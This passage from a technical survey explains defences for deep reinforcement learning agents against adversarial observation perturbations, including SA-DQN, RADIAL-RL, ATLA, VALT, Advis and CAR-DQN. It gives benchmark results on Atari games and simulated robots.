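For Atari, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 per pixel and a ten-step gradient attack that tries to make the agent choose any action other than its preferred one. The cells again show natural and attack rewards:

| Game | DQN | Adversarial training | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
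| Freeway | 34.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1308 / 56 | 1126 / 9 | 1245 / 1006 | 1235 / 1232 |

On Pong, the attack made DQN go from winning every point to losing every point, but SA-DQN still won every point. Training with convex relaxation had a clear advantage over training with gradient search in these experiments. On a fourth game, RoadRunner, the agent trained with convex relaxation scored about 44,700 with or without the attack, while the one trained with gradient search fell from 34,032 to 20,402. Giving the attack 50 steps instead of ten did not lower the rewards of the convex-relaxation agents further.

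An earlier defence by Fischer and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a DQN agent while resisting perturbations. It earned lower rewards under attack than SA-DQN with convex relaxation on Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, even though it faced a weaker, four-step attack. It scored slightly higher on Freeway, with 32.5 points.

The Atari attack, however, is designed only to change the agent's action, whether or not the new action is worse. These results show that SA-DQN's preferred action is hard to change, but an attack designed to lower reward would be a harder test for any agent whose action can still be changed in some states.

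### Why attacking the agent during training did not work

Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, trains the network on perturbed images with the correct labels. Earlier researchers applied it to agents by attacking their observations during training and keeping the usual learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call this naive adversarial training, and in 2020 it made PPO agents almost useless. Without an attack at test time, the Walker2d agent earned a negative reward when half of its training steps had been attacked, and its reward fell further to −113 when all of them had been.

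A classifier's training image keeps its correct label after a small perturbation, but an agent is not given the correct action and has to find good ones by trial and error. It also learns from the situations that its own behaviour creates, so if false observations make a walking robot fall at every attempt, it gathers little experience of walking. The penalty avoids this because the agent explores with true observations and is trained to keep the action it would choose in the true state when the observation is perturbed.

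Attacks used in training can also be too weak to teach the agent much. The PPO agents were trained against the critic attack, which minimises the wrong quantity for PPO and did little damage in tests. On DDPG tasks, adversarial training usually left the natural reward intact, but it improved the reward under attack only slightly on Reacher and Walker2d and lowered it on the other three tasks.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated adversarial training with the critic attack in 2021, their Hopper agent earned 2,755 without an attack, compared with 174 in 2020, and their Walker2d agent earned 4,058. The 2020 collapse therefore probably depended on details of the training and is not an inevitable result of the method. However, the new agents again lacked robustness. Under the strongest attack, they earned 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, less than ordinary PPO agents did. On HalfCheetah they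 earned more than ordinary agents, 447 against −660, but still lost over 90 per cent of their natural reward.

These failures involve attacks that follow a critic's gradient, so training against a stronger adversary that learns together with the agent could still work.

### A similar penalty for faster learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced nearly the same penalty at about the same time in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, mainly to help agents learn from less data. They argue that, because of the physics of many control tasks, similar states call for similar actions, so ruling out abrupt changes in action leaves fewer policies to search through.

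Shen and colleagues added the penalty to TRPO and DDPG. For TRPO they used Jeffrey's divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. These are equal when both normal distributions have the same spread, so the penalty then differs from SA-PPO's only by a constant. For DDPG they used the squared distance between actions instead of SA-DDPG's plain distance. Squaring makes small shifts count for very little, since a shift of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.04 and a shift of 0.02 gives only 0.0004. Because the gradient is zero at the true state, they started the search at a random point nearby and then took ordinary gradient steps.

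A second version for DDPG leaves the actor alone and penalises changes in the critic:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(Q(s,a) - Q(\hat s,a)\big)^2$$

The critic does not choose actions after training, so this version can protect the agent only indirectly, by guiding the actor towards smoother behaviour.

In tests with ten agents per method, the penalised agents earned higher average rewards on four simulated robots and varied less between training runs. Their rewards also fell more slowly as the observation errors grew. The attack searched for the largest change in action, as the penalty does, so these tests had the same weakness as testing SA-PPO only with MAD. But Shen and colleagues used different software and TRPO instead of PPO, so their results still support Zhang and colleagues' finding that the penalty can raise natural reward as well as robustness.

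### RADIAL-RL: counting harmful changes more

SA-PPO and SA-DDPG penalise a change of action by its size, whether or not it would do harm. SA-DQN's hinge likewise ignores how much worse the competing action is. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, designed a family of losses called RADIAL-RL that takes the consequences into account. It mixes an ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

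$$L_{\text{RADIAL}} = \kappa\, L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

In this formula κ weights the ordinary loss, so a larger κ means less emphasis on robustness, the reverse of its role in SA-PPO.

For DQN, interval bound propagation gives an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ and a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ for each action's estimated value within the perturbation set. The adversarial loss compares the action a that the agent took with every alternative y:

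$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\,\max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\big)$$

Q_diff(y) is how far the network's value for y falls below its value for a on the true observation, or zero if its value for y is higher. The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, plus a safety margin. The penalty for an overlap is therefore small if the two actions are almost equally good and large if y is much worse than a.

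Suppose the network estimates a value of 2.0 for action a and values of 1.9 and 0.5 for the two alternatives, and a perturbation can move each estimate up or down by 0.6. RADIAL-DQN's loss is 0.1 × (2.5 − 1.4 + 0.05) = 0.115 for the first alternative and 1.5 × (1.1 − 1.4 + 0.75) = 0.675 for the second, so most of the loss comes from the much worse action. SA-DQN's hinge uses only the largest gap, which is 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1 for the first alternative, so it would penalize a switch that lowers the estimated value by only 0.1.

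For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues compute the worst value the ordinary training loss could take under perturbation. This loss uses the lowest probability the perturbed policy could give to an action that turned out better than expected, and the highest it could give to one that turned out worse. Training then makes it hard for a perturbation to suppress good actions or trigger bad ones, without requiring the whole policy to stay the same.

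Their tests on Atari also show how far SA-DQN's protection extends beyond the budget it trained for. Both kinds of agent trained at 1/255 and then faced larger gradient attacks:

| Game and agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
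| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |

SA-DQN withstood an attack of three times its training budget on Pong but failed almost completely at five times. RADIAL-DQN withstood attacks better in these games and took 17 hours to train instead of 35. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on the overlap loss. It uses this loss rather than RADIAL-DQN's alternative, an upper bound on the ordinary loss, because the overlap loss worked better in practice.

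These tests again used simple attacks. Some agents scored slightly higher under attack than without it. On Freeway, for example, RADIAL-DQN's score rose from 33.2 to 33.4. Oikarinen and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradient attack is weak, since it changes actions without regard to reward.

They therefore proposed a harsher test, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the test finds every action that could rank first within the computed limits and makes the agent take the one it rates lowest. On RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored zero in this test and RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770. The zero shows that a score of 44,300 under a gradient attack is weak evidence of safety. It does not prove that a real attack could ruin SA-DQN's performance, because the computed limits may include changes that no allowed frame can cause.

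On robot tasks, RADIAL-PPO's advantage was smaller and less consistent. Under the MAD attack with a budget of 0.15, it earned a reward of 3,895 on Walker2d, compared with 3,652 for SA-PPO and 670 for PPO. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO did slightly better, earning 4,173 to RADIAL-PPO's 4,009. These comparisons did not include the RS attack, so they don't show which method is more robust to an attack designed to reduce reward.

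RADIAL-PPO also remained robust in unfamiliar situations. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of FruitBot, a game with randomly generated levels, and tested them on the full range. Under attack at 5/255, RADIAL-PPO scored 25.8 and PPO scored 8.5, although both scored about 26 without an attack.

### The 2021 re-test with learned adversaries

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also tested SA-PPO against their learned adversaries. For each robot they tried values of κ from one millionth to 1 and kept the value whose median agent had the highest worst-case reward. The table shows the natural reward, the reward under RS and the lowest reward under any of six kinds of attack, including the learned adversaries.

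| Robot | PPO: natural / lowest | SA-PPO: natural | SA-PPO: under RS | SA-PPO: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 |
| Walker2d | 4472 / 1086 | 4487 | 3808 | 2908 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 |

The learned adversaries were the strongest attack on all four SA-PPO agents. On Walker2d and Ant, they lowered scores by about 900 points more than RS did, so SA-PPO was less robust than the earlier tests had suggested. It still outperformed PPO, and its agents kept moving forwards even on Ant and HalfCheetah.

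On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO kept 83 per cent of its natural reward under the strongest attack. But its natural reward was only about half of PPO's, so an operator who expects no attacks would prefer PPO.

A stronger penalty does not necessarily protect the agent more. On Hopper, κ = 0.03 gave the best results, and at κ = 1 the natural reward fell to 1,436. No value of κ raised the attack reward to that of the best agents trained against a learned adversary.

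Zhang and colleagues explain this limit by distinguishing two weaknesses. The penalty corrects the first, a network that reacts too sharply to small changes in its input. The second is a policy that leaves too little room for error, like that of the agent on the small grid. If that agent had to act the same way on neighbouring squares, it couldn't turn where its route turns. It needs a different route, but training with the penalty doesn't expose it to the misleading observations from which it could learn one.

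## Training against adversaries that learn, and agents with memory

The robustness penalty smooths a network, but the agent on the small grid had no network. An adversary drove that agent into a trap by misreporting its square. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent +1 for reaching a target, which ended the game, and −1 for each visit to a trap. They reported its total reward under attack as minus infinity, although with their discount factor of 0.9 the discounted total cannot fall below −10.

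An agent that may misjudge its position needs a safer route. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) compare a short, narrow bridge over a valley, which is better in clear weather, with a longer, wider one, which is better in fog. An agent can learn to prefer the wide bridge if its training includes the consequences of misjudging its position.

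### What past observations reveal

When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process. An agent facing a fixed adversary ν has a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that this problem is partially observable, where the agent in state s observes ŝ with probability ν(ŝ | s). The best policy for such a problem usually depends on past observations as well as the current one.

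For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered squares moves one square to the right at every step, and the adversary can shift each report of its position by at most one square. The agent can keep a list of the squares it might be on. After each move, it shifts each entry one square to the right, then crosses out the squares the new report rules out.

| Report | Squares the report allows | Squares reachable from the last list | New list |
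|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | any | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6 |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 7 |

After three reports the agent knows that it is on square 7, although the last report was 8. But if the adversary adds one to every report, the reports are 5, 6, 7 and the list of possible squares always has three entries. The agent can correct the reports by subtracting one only if it knows the adversary's rule, not just its budget.

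Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use lists of this kind. (They are not the Sun and Zheng who developed PA-AD.) They note that, unlike in a standard partially observable problem, the agent does not know the adversary's rule once deployed. Their agent therefore finds each action's lowest Q-value across the remaining states and takes the action for which that value is highest. Exact lists are impractical in large environments, so a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, predicts a set of possible states instead.

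For the grid, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with memory against the same adversary that had trapped the agent. The policy is a controller with eight internal states, which amount to only three bits of memory. Each observation moves the controller from one internal state to another, and the internal state determines the action. The controller still almost cancelled the adversary's effect and earned close to the perfect reward. This result covers only the adversary that the controller was built for, and a new adversary trained against the controller might do more harm.

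Exact methods of this kind work only in small environments. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* lets both the agent and the adversary adapt. Its algorithm splits each time step in two: the adversary chooses an observation in one half, and the agent acts in the other. A discount factor of √γ per half-step leaves the total reward unchanged. The paper's tests include planning 12 steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway, which covers only a small part of a game. The paper also uses the three-state world to prove that even an agent with memory may have no policy that is best from every starting state.

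### Alternating training

For robots, Zhang and colleagues gave up on exact solutions and let two networks learn in turn. They call the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). One round runs as follows:

1. The adversary's weights stay fixed. It sees the true state s, while the agent sees only the false observation ŝ and acts on it. The program records the false observations, actions and rewards.
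2. PPO updates the agent to earn more reward.
3. The agent's weights now stay fixed while the program collects new episodes for the adversary, as in the learned attack.
4. PPO updates the adversary.

The agent must learn from ŝ rather than the true state, because PPO makes an action more or less probable for the input that led to it. If a car brakes after a false reading and the outcome is good, training should make braking more likely for that reading. If training used the true state instead, the car would learn a response to something it had not observed. Zhang and colleagues found that using true states to train the policy and its critic gave worse results.

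Unlike an SA-PPO agent, an ATLA agent falls over during training when the adversary misleads it, so it can learn to walk with more margin for error.

Another version gives the agent memory with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network trained here over sequences of up to 100 steps. The last version adds the robustness penalty to the LSTM agent. It looks for the largest change in action with only two steps of noisy gradient search, because convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for LSTMs.

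### Results on four robots

Zhang and colleagues tested these agents in the same way as SA-PPO in 2021. They picked the median of 21 agents based on results under four older attacks, and the table gives that agent's lowest average reward under any of the six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1259 | −886 | −513 |
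| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2213 | 2170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1224 | 3219 | 2485 | 716 |
| SA-PPO | 1076 | 2908 | 3028 | 2511 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 1772 | 3239 | 4806 | 3765 |

Memory alone gave little protection and even lowered the result on HalfCheetah. An agent that always receives true observations in training has no chance to learn how to use its memory against false ones. With ATLA, the LSTM raised the worst-case reward on every robot, although the gain of 315 points on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between episodes.

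SA-PPO beat ATLA with an LSTM on HalfCheetah and by a wide margin on Ant. Ant has 111 sensor readings, so its adversary must learn 111 changes at every step, and it was probably too weak to train the agent well. Adding SA-PPO's penalty to ATLA with an LSTM gave the best results on all four robots, which supports the idea that a fragile network and a fragile policy need separate remedies. On Walker2d, however, the penalty added only 20 points.

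Zhang and colleagues did not test an LSTM agent trained with the penalty but without an adversary, so it is unclear how much of the combination's success depends on alternating training.

### What alternating training costs

The agent and the adversary each need their own training episodes, because the adversary has to practise against the current agent. Nakanishi and colleagues count 10 million steps for ATLA on the three smaller tasks and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as for PPO in their comparison. Sun and Zheng consider ATLA's training demands prohibitive for Atari games.

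Alternating between training the agent and training the adversary can also produce cycles. In the corridor, an adversary might add one to every report until the agent learns to subtract one. If the adversary then switches to subtracting one, the agent's estimate of its position is off by two squares, when trusting the report would have left it off by only one. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes two ways this happens. Training becomes unstable if the adversary changes too quickly, and an agent that trains too long against one adversary forgets how to handle earlier ones. The usual remedy, according to the survey, is to update the adversary more often than the agent.

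Zhang and colleagues updated the agent and the adversary once each per round and reported that training converged reliably, but robustness did not rise steadily. On Hopper, their combined agent earned 3,181 under the Robust Sarsa (RS) attack after 80 per cent of training and 2,244 at the end.

Even stable training may prepare an agent for only one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) tested this with adversaries that disturb the dynamics rather than the observations. Agents trained against a single adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three adversaries were generally robust to adversaries from other runs.

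*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) presents a method that does not train against any particular adversary. The method estimates how likely each possible true state is, given the observations. It then compares the reward an action would earn if the observed state were the true one with the action's average reward over the possible states. If an action would earn 10 in the observed state but 6 on average, the error is 4. Training seeks high reward while keeping the sum of these errors over time small, so a false observation should reduce the agent's reward by less, even when it changes the action.

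### Deriving the adversary from the agent's critic

PPO discards its episodes after each update, whereas off-policy algorithms such as DDPG and soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse stored experience and so need far fewer steps. But off-policy algorithms are poorly suited to ATLA, because its adversary needs episodes from an agent that stays fixed for a while.

Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary's separate learning process. Whatever the agent loses, the adversary gains, so the agent's critic already contains the adversary's values. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for random behaviour, the value to the adversary of showing ŝ in state s is

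$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here Q estimates the agent's future reward under attack, not its reward with true observations. The method, virtual alternative training (VALT), then makes harmful observations more probable:

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\;\propto\; p(\hat s \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big)$$

The distribution p is uniform over the perturbation set. With α = 1, an observation that makes the agent lose two more points than another does is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. A smaller α concentrates the probability on the worst observations, and a very large α gives uniform noise.

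VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS instead mixes uniform noise with the worst observation a gradient search can find. Neither version needs extra episodes.

The table shows the lowest reward under eight attacks for the median agent of each method. SAC and VALT used between 0.5 and 3 million steps.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
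| PPO with penalty | 1528 | 281 | 2839 | 3196 |
| ATLA | 1806 | 2359 | 3504 | 2408 |
| SAC | 2979 | 337 | −51 | −1953 |
| SAC with penalty | 2947 | 5180 | 2026 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3212 | 3442 | 4647 | 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2986 | 4981 | 3584 | 2757 |

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS beat ATLA with a tenth of the data. On Hopper, ordinary SAC did almost as well as VALT, so most of VALT's advantage over ATLA there comes from using SAC. On Walker2d, SAC with the penalty did best. On Ant, PPO with the penalty remained ahead, but it took 10 million steps instead of 3 million.

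Nakanishi and colleagues also tried actually alternating between training a SAC agent and training a PPO adversary. This did worse than VALT-EPS on all four robots, though only by 14 points on Hopper, and needed at least 5 million extra steps. They suspect that the two learners are hard to keep in balance. VALT-SOFT failed on Ant when all the training observations were false, but an even mix of true and false observations generally worked well.

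### Reweighting recorded episodes

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses ordinary episodes to estimate the damage of an attack, without an adversary or an extra network. Importance sampling is a standard way to judge one policy using episodes from another. It gives more weight to episodes that the policy being judged would have been more likely to produce.

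Their method, Advis, starts from the worst-case action probabilities of RADIAL-PPO, π_wc. RADIAL-PPO uses them one step at a time, while Advis multiplies them along the episode:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

Suppose every step of a successful episode depends on an action with probability 0.8, which an adversary could lower to 0.6. Each step then multiplies the episode's weight by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so after three steps the weight is 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. The estimated reward under attack therefore falls when success requires many fragile decisions in a row. But after 20 steps the weight is only 0.003, and a few unusual episodes can dominate the estimate. Advis limits this problem by using short stretches of each episode, rescaling the weights and raising the budget gradually.

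Training then either maximises the estimated reward under attack or penalises the gap between that estimate and the normal reward. No version was best on every robot. The estimate is also approximate because Advis finds the worst case for each action separately, and a single false observation may not be able to produce all of these worst cases.

In the tests, every method had 2 million steps and a network without memory, and no method borrowed another's penalty. Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers. The lowest rewards were:

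| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1129 | 401 | 3796 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 859 | 543 | 4028 |
| ATLA | 869 | 222 | 343 |
| ATLA with PA-AD as the adversary | 615 | 1624 | 1934 |
| Advis | 1569 | 2155 | 4111 |

Advis did best on all three robots, but its lead over RADIAL-PPO on HalfCheetah is well within the spread of the results. Its agents also earned less reward than ATLA's when nobody attacked them. With similar batch sizes, Advis trained in about two-thirds of the time ATLA took.

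ATLA scored 343 on HalfCheetah, far below the 2,170 reported in 2021, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the new agents trained for less time and faced many more attackers. Andam and colleagues did not test the strongest version from 2021, which combined ATLA with an LSTM and the penalty. They also left out Belaire and colleagues' method, which had not converged after 2 million steps.

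The tests gave further evidence that agents adapt to the adversary they train with. On Walker2d, the agent trained against PA-AD scored 3,737 points under PA-AD and 4,701 under the learned adversary of 2021, but only 1,624 under RS. Andam and colleagues also tested 432 PA-AD settings against each of six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5 per cent for each defence, so a test with few settings can easily miss the one that defeats a particular agent.

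### Cleaning the observations instead

An older line of defence leaves the trained policy unchanged and tries to repair its input. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations and flags an observation when the reconstruction differs too much from what was received. The denoiser then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one.

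The denoiser was trained on recorded observations with attacks applied to them, so no robot had to fall during training. This would matter for real robots, which training with ATLA could damage.

They compared the defence with ATLA on five robots, using policies trained by PPO and by TD3, a successor to DDPG. The defence had the higher worst-case reward in five of the ten comparisons. Four of those five used TD3 policies, although the ATLA agents had been trained by PPO. Among PPO policies, ATLA did better on four of the five robots. On Ant, its worst-case reward was 3,765, compared with 1,042 for the defence.

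The attackers in this comparison did not know about the defence. When Xiong and colleagues let them target the detector and denoiser too, rewards fell by up to 28 per cent in some cases but rose in others, once by 63 per cent. An informed attacker can always use the old attack, so where rewards rose, the search for a better one failed. The true worst-case reward is probably lower than these tests suggest.

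## Whether robustness costs ordinary performance

Agents trained to resist false observations often earn less reward when their observations are true. In 2021 results on HalfCheetah, for example, SA-PPO's natural reward was about half of PPO's. One explanation is that this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that ignores its observations to avoid being misled also loses the useful information in them. In the three-state example, where the policy takes the right action with probability 0.5 + δ, raising δ increases the reward on true observations and reduces the reward under attack by the same amount.

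The opposite explanation is that the best ordinary policy is already robust and training fails to find it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, worked out a condition under which this is true.

### When the best ordinary policy is already robust

Let Q*(s, a) be the ordinary optimal Q-function, the highest total reward an agent can expect after action a when nobody interferes. The intrinsic neighbourhood of a true state s contains only the allowed observations that call for the same best action:

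$$B^*(s) = \{\, \hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \,\}$$

Suppose a car should brake whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres away, and its distance reading can be wrong by up to 1 metre. At 10 metres, braking is the correct response to every allowed reading, so the intrinsic neighbourhood is the whole perturbation set. At 19.5 metres, the adversary can report 20.5, for which the correct response is to drive on, so the intrinsic neighbourhood is smaller than the perturbation set.

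Under the consistency assumption, the two sets are identical in every state. The best ordinary policy then picks an action that is best in the true state whatever the adversary shows, so it earns as much reward as it would without an attack. No policy can earn more, because a policy and its adversary together behave like one ordinary policy. The best ordinary policy is therefore also the best policy under attack, from every starting state, and robustness does not reduce ordinary performance.

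Li and colleagues express this with the consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator, which updates an estimate Q as follows:

$$(\mathcal T_{car} Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[ \min_{\hat s \in B(s')} Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat s, a')\big) \Big]$$

An ordinary Bellman update uses the highest Q-value in the next state s′. Here the adversary picks an observation ŝ, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value at ŝ, and the update uses the value of that action in the true state s′. Under the consistency assumption, the action with the highest Q* value at ŝ is also best in s′, so Q* is a fixed point of the operator.

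The ordinary update shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so it has only one fixed point. The CAR operator doesn't always shrink errors, because a tiny change in Q can switch the action that looks best for ŝ. It can also have other fixed points, as in the following example. An agent stands before a bridge. Going ahead earns 1 point and takes it onto the bridge, where going ahead again earns 10 points and ends the task. Turning ends the task in either position, earning 0 points before the bridge and −100 on it, because the agent falls. The adversary can report either position as the other.

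Going ahead is best in both places, so the consistency assumption holds. With γ = 0.99, the first step ahead is worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 points. Suppose the agent's current estimates favour turning before the bridge. Once the agent is on the bridge, the adversary can report "before the bridge" and make it turn and fall. The value of the first step under the CAR operator is therefore 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, which is worse than turning, so the updated estimates still favour turning. Training can therefore settle on estimates that never lead to a robust policy, even though one exists here.

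Li and colleagues proved that repeated updates bring the estimates near Q* in environments where rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly. The remaining error can be as large as 2γεL/(1 − γ), where L measures how sharply the environment changes from one state to the next. At γ = 0.99 this is 198εL, so the guarantee is weak unless the budget ε is small or the environment is very smooth.

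### The assumption in the three-state world

In the three-state world, the best action in S1 differs from the best action in S2 and S3, and the adversary may report any state. Each state's perturbation set therefore contains observations with different best actions, so the consistency assumption fails in all three states.

Q* is then no longer a fixed point, because the adversary can always make the agent take the wrong action in the next state. The first update lowers the value of the right action from 100 to 99.01 and that of the wrong action from 99 to 98.01. Further updates bring these values towards 1 and 0. The limits rank the actions as Q* does, so choosing the higher-valued action still gives the best ordinary policy, which does worse under this attack than tossing a coin.

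*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the assumption into a restriction on the adversary. Its intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP) replaces B(s) with the intrinsic neighbourhood B*(s). In the three-state world, the restricted adversary may swap S2 and S3 but must report S1 correctly, so the best ordinary policy keeps its full value of 100. With this restriction, the best ordinary policy is robust in any decision process. The result matters in practice only if the restriction takes little power away from a real adversary.

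### How rare the exceptions are

Li and colleagues proved that the two sets can differ only in states within ε of either a tie between two equally good actions or a sudden jump in Q* that changes the best action. They argue that both are very rare in complex tasks, so the states where the sets can differ fill a volume of roughly ε^d, where d is the number of coordinates. With ε = 0.01 and Hopper's 11 coordinates, that would be about 10⁻²².

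However, their proof of this figure requires Q* to be continuous and the ties to be finitely many points. If Q* is continuous on a connected space of two or more dimensions, a whole boundary of ties must separate the region where braking is best from the region where driving on is best, and finitely many points cannot form that boundary. The exceptional states then form a layer around the boundary, and for small budgets the layer's volume shrinks in proportion to ε, far more slowly than ε^d.

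The layer can also be very thick when observations have many coordinates. Suppose the best action depends on whether the average of DQN's 28,224 pixel values is above one half. A budget of 1/255 lets the adversary shift the average by 0.004. If every pixel value were random, about 98 per cent of images would be close enough to the boundary for this shift to change the best action.

The assumption is much more plausible for real game screens, which are not random. Two different screens usually differ by many brightness steps in at least some pixels, so changing each pixel by one step leaves the true screen identifiable and the right action unchanged. Li and colleagues show attacked Atari frames for which DQN changes its action although the best action stays the same.

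Robots and cars have less protection, because a position reading that is wrong by ε may be correct for another real position. A small volume of exceptional states can also do great damage if the agent passes through it on every trip.

### Why a small average error is not enough

DQN also aims at Q*, so if the best ordinary policy is robust, DQN's fragility needs explaining. Li and colleagues attribute it to how training measures the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for the current estimate. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which can leave large errors in a few states.

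In a simple example, the states form a line from 0 to 1, and the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.01. The agent's estimate of Q ranks the actions wrongly only in 50 intervals, each 0.00002 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. These intervals cover 0.1 per cent of the line, so the agent nearly always acts correctly on true observations. But every state is within 0.01 of an interval, so the adversary can trigger a wrong action anywhere.

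Li and colleagues proved that, in at least one decision process, such estimates exist however small the average error is. A small average of the squared errors, or of higher powers, doesn't rule them out either. Limiting the largest error does, because the estimate can rank two actions in the wrong order only if its errors on them add up to at least the true difference in their values. States near a true tie between actions remain vulnerable, but the isolated intervals disappear.

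Q* is unknown, so an estimate's distance from it cannot be measured during training, but the Bellman error can be used to bound it. If the estimate's Bellman error is at most x for every state and action, the estimate differs from Q* by at most x/(1 − γ), which is 100x at γ = 0.99. A small average Bellman error does not guarantee this bound.

### CAR-DQN and the evidence from Atari

No program can check the error on every possible screen. Li and colleagues therefore built CAR-DQN, which approximates the largest error within each batch of recorded steps. One update runs as follows:

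1. For each recorded step i, the program computes the ordinary DQN target, yᵢ, from the reward and the true next state.
2. It searches the perturbation set of sᵢ for the observation ŝ whose estimated value Q(ŝ, aᵢ) is furthest from yᵢ.
3. It gives steps with larger errors more weight.
4. It updates the network to reduce the weighted sum of the errors.

The loss is

$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \big| y_i - Q(\hat s, a_i) \big|, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp(\text{error}_i/\lambda)$$

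With λ = 1, errors of 2 and 1 receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27. As λ approaches zero, only the largest error counts, and when λ is very large, all errors count equally. The loss trains the Q-values for false observations towards the ordinary target. It therefore has no separate penalty that, like SA-DQN's hinge, could favour a stable but wrong action.

The table shows natural reward and the lower of the rewards under two attacks with a budget of 1/255. "Gradient" marks training methods that searched for the worst observation, and "bounds" marks those that bounded its effect.

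| Training | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.9 / 0 | 1317 / 0 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, gradient | 33.6 / 21.1 | 1249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN, gradient | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1307 / 1243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1236 / 1232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL-DQN, bounds | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1342 / 1342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| CAR-DQN, bounds | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1350 / 1347 | 49,398 / 47,526 |

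On Pong, all five robust agents won every point with and without an attack. CAR-DQN's advantage was clearest with the gradient search, where its reward under attack on RoadRunner was more than double SA-DQN's. At larger attack budgets on that game, RADIAL-DQN was more robust. With a budget of 5/255 per pixel, it scored 23,248 under the gradient attack, compared with 15,592 for CAR-DQN with bounds.

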